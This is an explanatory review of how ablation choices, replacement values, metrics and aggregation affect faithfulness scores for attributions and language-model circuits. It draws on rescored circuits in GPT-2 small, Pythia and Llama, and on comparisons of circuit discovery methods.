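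Normalization makes comparisons between models fairer, and such comparisons are common. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared raw scores across models. One was by Hase and colleagues, so some of the change in scores after counterfactual training may come from a change in the limits. Normalized scores still depend on the replacement value, because the limits depend on it too. Edin and colleagues used the placeholder token, but GPT-2 has none, so for that model they used the token that marks the end of a text. Their comparisons between GPT-2 and the other models therefore mix two replacement values.

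### Attributions with larger average scores

A related problem affects the "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which were meant to avoid the strange inputs created by cutting out a fixed set of words. Soft sufficiency keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, and soft comprehensiveness removes each word with that probability. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method with larger attribution scores on average therefore keeps more words in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test. This tends to improve its results on both tests, whether or not it found the right words.

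Two attributions for a four-word text, (0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.81, 0.25, 0.09, 0.09), rank the words identically, and the second is the first with every score squared. But the sufficiency test keeps 2 words on average with the first and only 1.24 with the second. Huang and Chan's correction raises all of an attribution's scores to whatever power makes the expected share of words kept equal to a target. With the same target, these two attributions become identical. Huang and Chan then repeat the test for targets from 0 to 1 and take the area under the resulting curve.

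The correction removes differences that come only from the average size of the scores, but it does not specify how the model should process the perturbed text. Huang and Chan define two versions of the test, one in which the model recomputes its attention weights after the perturbation and one in which it keeps the weights from the original text. In experiments with Llama and Mistral models, their explanation method, Grad-ELLM, did well on the corrected comprehensiveness metric, but no method was consistently best on the corrected sufficiency metric.

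## Published language-model circuits scored again with other ablations

Circuit scores, like attribution scores, depend on test settings, including the replacement value. Miller and colleagues rescored three circuits that other researchers had published, changing only the tests. The best-known circuit had a published score of 87%, but other reasonable tests gave it scores above 100% or below 0%.

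### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues break an ablation test into six choices. The last column shows the choices behind the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit in GPT-2 small.

| Choice | Options | Original test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, attention heads, neurons, learned features | attention heads |
| Component | nodes, edges, whole paths | nodes |
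| Replacement value | zero, mean, resample, noise | mean |
| Token positions | every position, or all except those the circuit names | all except those named |
| Direction | corrupt a normal run, or restore a corrupted one | corrupt a normal run |
| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it | everything outside it |

Researchers also have to choose an output metric, such as the logit difference, the probability of the right answer or accuracy. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues surveyed each used a different combination of these choices.

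Granularity matters because the test doesn't measure the contribution of components outside the chosen units. To score their circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left the MLPs, the network's other main type of component, intact. When they separately knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Their 87% is therefore the score of 26 heads working with all the MLPs.

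Suppose head A sends its output to heads B, C and D, and the circuit includes all four heads but only the edge from A to B. A node test does not replace A's output, because A belongs to the circuit, so B, C and D all receive it as normal. An edge test gives B the normal output but gives C and D a replacement. A path test is stricter still, because it distinguishes the path that goes from A through B directly to the output from one that also passes through a later head. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues did not run path tests.

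The last two choices in the table combine into four different tests.

| Prompt the model runs on | What researchers overwrite | What a good circuit should do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | the circuit, with corrupted activations | destroy the performance |
| Corrupted | the circuit, with normal activations | restore the performance |
| Normal | everything outside the circuit, with corrupted activations | maintain the performance |
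| Corrupted | everything outside the circuit, with normal activations | leave the model unable to answer |

Researchers can measure how closely a circuit's behavior resembles the full model's by restoring the circuit's activations in a corrupted run or by corrupting everything outside the circuit in a normal run. These tests are not equivalent, because restored information can also travel along edges that the circuit leaves out, so the rest of the network may contribute to the output. When everything outside the circuit is corrupted, information from the normal prompt can reach the output only through the circuit.

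### What each ablation removes

An activation on prompt $x$ can be split into $\mu+\delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is the average over a reference set of prompts and $\delta(x)$ is the part particular to $x$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare zero and mean ablation. The split also extends easily to resample ablation.

| Ablation | Value written in | What it removes | What it adds |
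|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ | nothing |
| Mean | $\mu$ | $\delta(x)$ | nothing |
| Resample | $\mu+\delta(x')$ | $\delta(x)$ | information about another prompt, $x'$ |

Suppose a head's activation averages 5 and is 7 on the current prompt. Zero ablation replaces the 7 with 0, mean ablation replaces it with 5, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's activation on another prompt, which might be 2. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice. A fourth option, noise, adds large random numbers to the input token embeddings and uses the resulting activations, which can be unlike those in normal use.

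Mean ablation isn't fully defined until researchers name the reference set, meaning the prompts they average over. Miller and colleagues agreed when a reader raised this in the discussion of a post that accompanied their paper. The choice matters in Wang and colleagues' task because every prompt contains a repeated name. An average over those prompts would preserve the information that some name is repeated, which the model needs. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names. They also took a separate average for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

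### The circuit for "Mary" and "John" again

Indirect object identification is the task of choosing between the two names in a prompt. Wang and colleagues built the prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The corrupted version keeps the template but uses three unrelated names, so no name repeats and there is no single right answer, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

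In the published circuit, some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. Miller and colleagues changed parts of the test on which this circuit had scored 87%.

| Change to the test | Effect on the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | much higher, with a median well over 100% when the test respects the circuit's token positions |
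| Resample instead of mean ablation | lower (statistically significant for nodes but not for edges) |
| Ablate at every token position | lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | steadily higher |
| Use only prompts with the repeated name first ("John and Mary … John") | higher than with the other order |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | much higher |

The edge result is the hardest to reconcile with the original claim. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so an edge test at those positions matches their hypothesis best. In that test, the circuit alone typically favors the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does, presumably because some of the connections it leaves out normally weaken that effect.

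Mean ablation gave lower scores when the average came from very few prompts. With a single prompt, the average is that prompt's activation, so the test becomes a resample ablation, which also gave lower scores. Miller and colleagues suspect that noisy averages from a few prompts push the model toward particular wrong names, while averages over many prompts only erase information. About four prompts were enough to reproduce the published 87%. Unlike switching between mean and resample ablation, adding prompts estimates the same average more accurately, so a score that rises with the number of prompts was partly measuring estimation error.

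Two criteria already conflicted in Wang and colleagues' own experiments. They compared their circuit with a naive one that omitted the backup heads and the heads that work against the right name. The naive circuit scored better on faithfulness, because its average logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, against 0.46 for the published circuit. The published circuit did better on completeness, which measures how similar the circuit and the full model stay when researchers remove the same heads from both. Removing whole groups of heads made the naive circuit diverge from the full model, which still had its backup heads. However, when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, both circuits failed badly. The gap for the published circuit reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

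### One percentage for many prompts

A researcher with many prompts can average the logit differences first and then divide, or divide for each prompt and then average the percentages. Wang and colleagues did the first. Take two invented prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | |

The ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.25, or 89%. The average of the ratios is (75% + 200%) / 2, or 137.5%. The circuit scores below the full model on the first measure and above it on the second. Because Prompt 2's logit differences are small, it has little influence on the first measure but dominates the second.

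Dividing prompt by prompt can also produce absurd values. If the difference between the right and wrong names is only 0.01 in the full model but 2 in the circuit, the score is 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found several outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. On the roughly 0.7% of prompts where GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name above the right one, the denominator is negative, so a circuit that gets the right answer has a negative score. These are good reasons to average before dividing, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also does.

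But averaging first hides errors that cancel out. In the example, the circuit misses the model's logit difference by 1 on the first prompt and by 0.5 on the second, an average miss of 0.75. The averages differ by only 0.25 because the circuit is too low on one prompt and too high on the other. Miller and colleagues found that this happens in the real circuit. The spread across the middle half of the prompts, which extreme outliers don't affect, was as wide as 50%. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

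### Docstring and Sports Players

The second circuit comes from a four-layer attention-only model. The model reads the start of a Python function whose arguments include "file", "run" and "client", then a docstring that has already described "file" and "run", and should predict "client" next. Heimersheim and Janiak published the circuit and measured how often the correct argument had the highest logit. They resample-ablated whole nodes without separating token positions, although their circuit specifies edges and positions.

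Miller and colleagues tested the circuit as written. When they ablated edges, mean ablation gave much better scores than resample ablation, so the choice between them could have made the original researchers more or less confident in their circuit. Separating token positions lowered the scores, which suggests that much of the circuit's computation happens at positions that its description omits. The probability of the right answer also varied widely from prompt to prompt.

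The third circuit concerns factual recall in Pythia-2.8B. After an example about Tiger Woods and golf, the model has to complete "Phil Simms plays the sport of" with "football". The corrupted prompt names an athlete from another sport, such as Babe Ruth. The accuracy score covers only football, basketball and baseball, so random guessing gets 33%.

Miller and colleagues found that the model scored about 33% when they mean-ablated all of it and 0% when they resample-ablated all of it. The circuit alone also scored 0% under resample ablation. An average over athletes contains no information about Phil Simms, so the model guesses. Activations from the Babe Ruth prompt contain evidence for baseball, so the model answers "baseball" every time. The circuit therefore has to outweigh false information under resample ablation, rather than just supply missing information as it does under mean ablation.

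The choice between the two floors also changes what intermediate scores mean. Suppose the full model gets every answer right and a circuit gets 50%. With a floor of 33%, the circuit closes about a quarter of the gap between the floor and the full model's score, since (50 − 33) / (100 − 33) ≈ 0.25, whereas with a floor of 0% it closes half.

The Sports Players result is weaker evidence against the original research than the other two. The researchers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, and Miller and colleagues accept that a low score for the whole circuit does not refute the original conclusion about the location.

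### Finding the components in the first place

Ablation settings also affect which components researchers identify as important. Researchers usually find these components with activation patching, often as the denoising experiment that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a component counts as important if restoring its normal activation in a corrupted run brings back "Paris".

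Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways to corrupt the prompt. One adds large random noise to the vectors for the key words. The other replaces the key words with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Earlier research with noise had located factual recall in the early and middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda also saw a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it was barely visible with replaced words. The noise peaks were two to five times higher. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, replacing words gave the sharper result.

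They also tried to rediscover the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit by corrupting the second mention of the repeated name. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average effect across heads. The table shows how many of the published heads each combination detected.

| Corruption and output metric | Copy the right name (3) | Detect the repeated name (2) | Steer attention away from it (4) | Work against the right name (2) | Detect repetition by pattern matching (2) |
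|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced word, probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise, probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Replaced word, logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With probability as the metric, each kind of corruption found six of the 13 heads, but the sets differed. Every combination of corruption and metric missed most of the heads that copy the right name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names instead of the repeated one, almost every technique found all three of those heads. They think that different corruptions trace different information through the model. If so, the choice of words to corrupt is part of the question being studied.

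They suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanism, and give some direct evidence. On normal prompts, the name-copying heads direct 58% of their attention to the right name, but with noise they attend almost equally to the two names (26% and 21%). Restoring the outputs of the heads that steer attention recovered the full logit difference after a word replacement but only 49% of it after noise. Noise also made one head that normally helps with the task appear harmful.

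Measuring effects by probability caused a separate error. The right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so patching a head could lower it by at most 0.03. A head counted as harmful only if its effect was more than two standard deviations below the average, which meant below −0.027 (the average was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015). One of the two heads known to work against the right name had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected. Corrupting with noise left a probability of 0.13, so harmful heads could have larger negative effects. A stronger corruption that changed all the names lowered the probability to 0.0005, and neither harmful head could be detected. Both were still detectable with the logit difference, which has no such floor.

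The choice of metric can reverse a conclusion about which part of the subject matters most. Researchers had claimed that GPT-2 XL processes a fact mainly at the last word-piece of its subject. Using word replacement, Zhang and Nanda found that the total effect at that position was 4.33 times the effect at the subject's middle positions when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. With noise and logit difference, it was 0.77 times, so the middle positions had the larger effect.

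Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words when a suitable substitute exists and measuring the logit difference. Their argument against using probability is strong because it rests on arithmetic, but they acknowledge that their argument against adding noise is more tentative. They tested models of at most 6 billion parameters.

### Wrong tests and open choices

Miller and colleagues say that some tests are wrong for a given claim, though they do not prescribe one correct procedure. If researchers describe a circuit as a set of edges, they should ablate edges, and if the circuit specifies token positions, the test should take those positions into account. By that rule, the original tests of the GPT-2 and Docstring circuits did not match the circuits as described, and part of the disagreement between old and new scores comes from correcting this mistake.

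The two tests use different replacement values, and Miller and colleagues use the name task to explain why this matters. GPT-2 small has to work out that the next word should be a name, and then which name. Mean ablation replaces activations with averages over the three-name prompts. These averages preserve the information that a name should come next, so a circuit can pass the test without the components that work this out. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include those components. Each test is correct for one version of the task. The researchers conclude that prompts alone don't define the task a circuit has to perform, and they demonstrate this on small compiled models whose algorithm is known.

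This argument justifies having separate scores for zero and mean ablation. It gives less reason to separate mean and resample ablation on the same three-name prompts, since both preserve what those prompts have in common. These two differ in whether the circuit must withstand misleading evidence, which few circuit descriptions address. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) offers a practical reason to prefer mean ablation, which led to much more complete circuits than activation patching did.

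### Larger and newer models

Researchers have since repeated parts of these comparisons on newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), which fine-tunes models so that a task depends on fewer edges, reports the closest match to the Docstring result. The selected Docstring circuits for Gemma-3-1B and two Llama-3.2 models had 97% to 100% accuracy when activations from corrupted prompts replaced the missing edges. Under mean ablation, which uses average activations instead, a 64-edge circuit for Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit for the 3-billion-parameter Llama both scored 0%, while a 512-edge circuit for the 1-billion-parameter Llama still scored 92%. Random guessing among the test's four possible answers would score 25%, so the 0% scores mean that the averages, which are supposed to be neutral, pushed the models toward wrong answers.

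Senthil Kumar found similar sensitivity to the choice of ablation in circuits from models without the extra fine-tuning, as long as the test ablated a similar share of the edges. The circuits that remained faithful when the ablation changed generally kept most of the network. This is consistent with the idea that the replacement value matters more as the test replaces more of the network.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared keeping whole nodes with keeping individual edges in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of words. The researchers extracted separate circuits for rare words, common words and the ranges in between, then took the edges that every kind of circuit shared. Accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99 when the test kept all the outgoing edges of the components involved,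 and between 0.12 and 0.62 when it kept only the shared edges. The gap was 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.85 for the largest.

Miller and colleagues found the opposite, with edge tests giving higher scores than node tests. The output metric may be one reason. Cutting extra edges can remove influences that hold down the right answer, which raises the logit difference. That difference has no upper limit, whereas accuracy cannot exceed 1. Whichever test scores higher, a node test's score is a poor guide to how well a set of edges performs.

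The replacement value also affected one of that study's conclusions. Some edges appeared only in the circuit for one range of word frequency. If these edges were specialized for that range, adding them to the shared edges should raise accuracy more on prompts from that range than on other prompts. The table shows the increase in accuracy for the three largest models.

| Model | Resample, own range | Resample, other ranges | Mean, own range | Mean, other ranges |
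|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 | 0.434 | 0.361 | 0.293 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.427 | 0.358 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.141 | 0.093 |

The advantage on the edges' own range was small but statistically significant in all five models under resample ablation, and not significant in any of them under mean ablation. Under zero ablation, the edges added almost nothing in the three models in the table. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the small advantage is a by-product of resample ablation. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence for this, because the circuits barely worked in that test. The mean-ablation result is ambiguous, because in those three models the advantage was larger under mean ablation (0.05 to 0.07) than under resample ablation (0.02 to 0.03). It probably missed significance because the measurements were noisier.

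Some results change little with the ablation method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models with about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. They removed circuits of attention heads and MLPs by zero and by mean ablation and measured the loss of accuracy. Across 180 combinations of model, task and circuit, the losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they had found the circuit. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. Removing a group of heads made it return to ordinary addition on every problem, whether the researchers used zeros, averages or values specific to each problem.

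Both of these studies removed the circuit and left the rest of the network running. The large discrepancies in the Pythia and Docstring experiments came from the reverse test, which keeps a small circuit and replaces everything else. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) ran both tests on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. When only the chosen heads were kept, scores varied more if the other heads were replaced with zeros instead of averages. In the larger model, a comparison group of heads often scored best when only one group was left running, but removing that group did much less damage than removing the circuit. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, or to zero ablation removing other heads that interfered with the task.

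Even when only a small part of the network is removed, though, the results can depend on the type of ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, in GPT-2 small on the name task. Ranking the heads by the effect of ablating them one at a time separated backups from other heads with a score of 0.60 under zero ablation, 0.69 under resample ablation, 0.70 under noise and 0.75 under mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study's own method, which ablates heads in combination, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four. Whatever the replacement value, ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find backups, because a backup does little while the main heads still work. Some of the sensitivity to the replacement value may therefore come from using a test poorly suited to finding backups.

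Other recent studies report how results vary with the evaluation method. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates each circuit in six ways and shows how its score changes with the kind of corrupted prompt. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps its sets of attention heads fixed and measures their effect by removal and by patching in both directions, without assuming that one of these procedures identifies the true circuit.

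## Circuit tests where the algorithm is known, and in automated discovery

Nobody knows the true circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small, so when two ablations disagree about a proposed circuit, one of them could be wrong. Researchers can check this in networks whose algorithm they wrote themselves. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer that carries out the program exactly. The transformer isn't trained, and anyone can read the program to see what each part of the network does.

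### A connection that carries only position

Miller and colleagues examined two Tracr models that Conmy and colleagues had used earlier to test automated circuit discovery. Reverse outputs its input sequence backwards. X-Proportion outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x" at each position. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

X-Proportion has two layers with one attention head each, but the program doesn't use the first head or the second MLP. The first MLP marks which characters are x's, and the second layer's head averages those marks over the positions up to the current one. To do this, the head needs each character's position, which it gets directly from the input.

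| Connection | What the network uses from it | In the circuit under zero ablation? | In the circuit under resample ablation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP | the characters | yes | yes |
| MLP to attention head | which characters are x's | yes | yes |
| Input to attention head | the positions | yes | no |
| Attention head to output | the proportion | yes | yes |

The code for the third position is the same whichever character occupies it. Zero ablation removes that code and makes the outputs wrong, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation substitutes the activation from another sequence, which contains the same position code, so the outputs stay right and the connection doesn't count. Mean ablation would also exclude it if researchers averaged separately at each position.

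Both answers are correct, even though the program is fully known. As with the name task, Miller and colleagues leave it to researchers to decide whether the shared information, here the positions, is part of the task.

### Three algorithms and the wrong answer key

Conmy and colleagues had tested three discovery algorithms on these models.

- ACDC starts from the whole network and works backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time and discarding it if the output barely changes.
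- Subnetwork Probing learns a mask over the network's components by gradient descent. The training rewards masks that ablate many components while keeping the output distribution close to the original.
- Head Importance Scoring uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each component, without running the ablations.

All three algorithms use resample ablation or approximate it, but the answer key contained the edges that zero ablation requires. Under resample ablation the position connection has no effect, so an algorithm that ranks edges by their effect can't distinguish it from unused edges. The algorithms therefore seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues replaced the key with the edges that resample ablation requires, all three recovered the circuits of both models perfectly.

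Miller and colleagues also rewrote Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Scoring to rate edges directly. The original versions rated nodes, and Conmy and colleagues then included every edge between two important nodes. Two important nodes can have an unimportant edge between them, so this procedure may be unable to rank the edges correctly. The perfect recovery therefore came after Miller and colleagues had matched both the units being rated and the ablation.

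The same mistake is harder to spot in trained models. Researchers often judge a discovery algorithm by how much its circuit overlaps with one that people found by hand. If the two searches used different ablations, the algorithm can lose points for omitting edges that its own ablation correctly shows to be unnecessary.

### High overlap, low faithfulness

Overlap can mislead for a second reason, unrelated to ablation. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its attention heads and MLPs, and ablating each one separately is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these ablations at once. EAP's circuits share many components with those found by hand. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) tested whether EAP's circuits also behave like the full model.

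On one of the six tasks, GPT-2 small has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, the heads EAP selected had no path from the input, so removing disconnected heads left an empty circuit. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP. Missing one edge hardly changes a circuit's overlap score, but it can disconnect everything downstream from the input.

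Hanna and colleagues also ran the circuit for each task on other tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of nodes in both divided by the number in either. Across all pairs, overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86. Much of that comes from the extreme cases, since circuits that share almost nothing fail on each other's tasks and identical circuits must succeed. Overlap predicted little in the middle range. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 0.61 of the model's performance on capitals, while the capitals circuit recovered only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it on other tasks.

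Hanna and colleagues propose a better approximation, EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the normal input, as Integrated Gradients does for input features. Its best result was on the category task, where one version reached full faithfulness with 2,000 edges, which circuits based on exact patching never did. Hanna and colleagues caution that this version may have left out heads that work against the right answer.

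### The least harmful replacement

Even if every ablation defines its own correct circuit, one ablation may measure importance better than the others, as Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They distinguish two ways a replacement value can damage the output. Deletion removes information about the current prompt, while spoofing inserts false information, as the Babe Ruth prompt did in the test of sports players. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the model needed the component.

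Their remedy is to replace the component with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^*=\underset{a}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\,M(x)\big)\right],$$

where $M(x)$ is the full model's output, $M_a(x)$ is its output when the component is fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

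Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No ablation whose replacement value is independent of the current prompt can have a lower average loss. This includes zero and mean ablation, which each use one particular constant, and resample ablation with a randomly chosen prompt, which draws its value from many possibilities. If three equally likely values give average losses of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and the last is the best constant, resampling averages 0.5 and optimal ablation gets 0.2. The extra 0.3 can't come from deleting information about the prompt, since the best constant also contains none.

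That extra loss was large in practice. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small on the name task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under random resampling and 33% of the loss under mean ablation.

The choice of ablation also changes how good manually found circuits appear. Li and Janson used a search algorithm to find better circuits for the name task and for a task in which the model must complete a span of years with a later year. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had 29% and 42% less loss than the manual ones, so the manual circuits were reasonably close to the best possible. Under the other ablations, even circuits with fewer edges than the manual ones had 84% to 85% less loss on the name task and 70% to 84% less on the years task.

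Li and Janson take this as support for their method, because careful manual research presumably found the important components. The argument is suggestive, but it uses a manual circuit as the reference, and the quality of that circuit is part of what is in question when different ablations give different results. A low loss is also weak evidence on its own, since the method selects the constant that minimizes it. The deletion argument is stronger because it rests on a proof, but it doesn't cover ablations that take replacement values from a corrupted copy of the same prompt. Those values depend on the prompt and may carry useful information about it.

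### A benchmark with fixed choices

Mueller and colleagues standardize the evaluation choices in their benchmark, MIB. For each prompt, it specifies the corrupted prompt whose activations replace everything outside the circuit. They also trained a model to solve the name task with a circuit they specified in advance. Because this model's true circuit is known, they could score discovery methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit above one from outside it (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

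The table compares that score with the area between the faithfulness curve and 1 (0 is best) on the name task in two ordinary models. The information flow routes method selects edges by how similar one component's output is to another's input, without ablation.

| Discovery method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, area (lower is better) | Llama 3.1 8B, area (lower is better) |
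|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | not run |
| EAP, corrupted prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

Exact patching has the best score in GPT-2 small but ranks the edges of the known circuit worse than chance. Information flow routes does fairly well on the known circuit but worse than random edges in Llama. The columns come from different models, so these are not strictly ranking reversals, but a researcher who relied on the known circuit alone would choose a different method from one who relied on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues point out that exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect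 of removing many edges at once.

Matching the ablation to the test mattered here too. EAP with corrupted prompts beat EAP with mean ablation on the area score for every model and task, which Mueller and colleagues expected because the benchmark's own test uses corrupted prompts. EAP with a simplified form of optimal ablation scored 0.30 in GPT-2 small, about the same as with mean ablation. On the known circuit, mean ablation was ahead by 0.05, but the random ranking scored 0.44, which suggests that these scores are noisy and the gap means little.

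Two scoring choices shape the rankings. First, a node counts as all of its outgoing edges, so circuits made of whole nodes can't be as small as circuits made of edges, and they score poorly. Second, the area weights each range of circuit sizes by the share of edges it spans, so half of the score comes from circuits that keep more than half of the network, and a tenth from circuits that keep less than 10%. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 5% of the edges and everything from 10% upward would score about 0.07, while the best score for any method on the benchmark's hardest science questions was 0.18. The area therefore gives little guidance to researchers who want a circuit small enough to understand, such as the 1% to 2% of edges that Hanna and colleagues aimed for.

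The same arithmetic explains the random baseline. If random edges recover nothing until half the network is present, the area is 0.5 for the first half and 0.25 for the second, or 0.75 in total. The random rankings scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

### The same search, different circuits

Repeating a search with the same method can give a different circuit, even when the model, task and ablation stay the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces this to three steps that any search for a small circuit needs: estimating an importance score for each edge on each input, combining the scores over a finite set of inputs, and selecting some edges. The scores vary from input to input even when researchers compute them exactly, and selection then amplifies small differences. If the cutoff is 0.100, an edge that averages 0.101 on one sample of prompts and 0.099 on another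 is in the first circuit but not the second.

The exact calculations cover only GPT-2 small on two tasks because they take so much compute, and the evidence for other models comes from approximations. The study's stability measures also count every edge equally, so the most important edges could stay the same even if less important ones change.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found such a core. They varied the words in the prompts while keeping the copying task, the ACDC algorithm and each model's cutoff fixed. They tested five Pythia models on words from four frequency ranges and on a mixture, running each combination three times with fresh prompts, which produced 75 circuits.

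| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap between runs on the same range of words | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Edge overlap between different ranges | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Edges that recur in all three runs on a range | 68–73% | 21–27% |

Changing the words altered the circuits only slightly more than repeating the search did. On prompts from another run, the circuits kept an average of 99.0% to 101.7% of their accuracy, depending on the model. In the four larger models, the edges found for at least three of the five kinds of prompts closed at least 99% of the performance gap between the edges common to all five and the full circuits. Unlike EAP's circuits, which had high overlap but poor faithfulness, these circuits have low overlap but are almost equally faithful.

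Each of the 75 circuits was more accurate than all 100 random sets of edges of the same size that the researchers drew for comparison. This rules out the possibility that any set of that size would do, but it is a weak test. The researchers did not require the random edges to connect, and a few percent of a network's edges, chosen at random, will rarely form an unbroken path from input to output. Removing the circuits reduced accuracy to 0% for 69 of them and to at most one right answer in 225 for the other six. Neither test can show which of several overlapping circuits is the right one, since they all pass.

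The discovery method made a much bigger difference than the words did. With the same number of edges in Pythia-1.4B, ACDC's circuits had an accuracy of 0.88 and EAP-IG's had 0.02. EAP-IG needed five times as many edges to reach 0.60. Mueller and colleagues nevertheless found EAP-IG the best method on average, though they did not include ACDC, and the two studies use different tasks and scores. ACDC kept less than 3% of the edges in that model, and circuits that small contribute less than 3% of the weight in the benchmark's area score.

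### Changing the units of the circuit

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* varies what a circuit consists of while keeping the task (again verb agreement), the model (Llama 3.1 8B) and the test (mean ablation of everything outside the circuit) fixed. An MLP expands its input into a long list of activations, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and then mixes them into a shorter output vector. Earlier studies had usually treated the entries of that output vector as "neurons". Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries at similar scores. The researchers suggest that the nonlinear function encourages individual activations to have distinct roles, which the mixing step then blurs.

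Many researchers had considered it settled that sparse autoencoders give much smaller circuits than neurons do. These autoencoders are additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of learned features, few of which are active at once. But with the activations as units and a better gradient-based scoring method called RelP, about 200 neurons were nearly perfect on both faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap.

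The conclusion also held under zero ablation. In a version of the experiment that searched without corrupted prompts, the activations remained the most compact unit, and RelP still beat Integrated Gradients. The conclusion carried over less well to coarser units. On MIB, where circuits consist of edges between whole heads and MLPs, RelP averaged 0.08 on Llama 3.1 8B, the same as plain EAP.

### What compiled models leave out

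In X-Proportion, an unused component has an effect of exactly zero, and each step of the program happens in one place. Trained networks, however, have backup heads, components with small effects, and several routes to the same answer. Using the same ablation in the search and the test removed the whole discrepancy in two compiled models. But the 75 Pythia circuits differ even though a single algorithm found them all with the same ablation.

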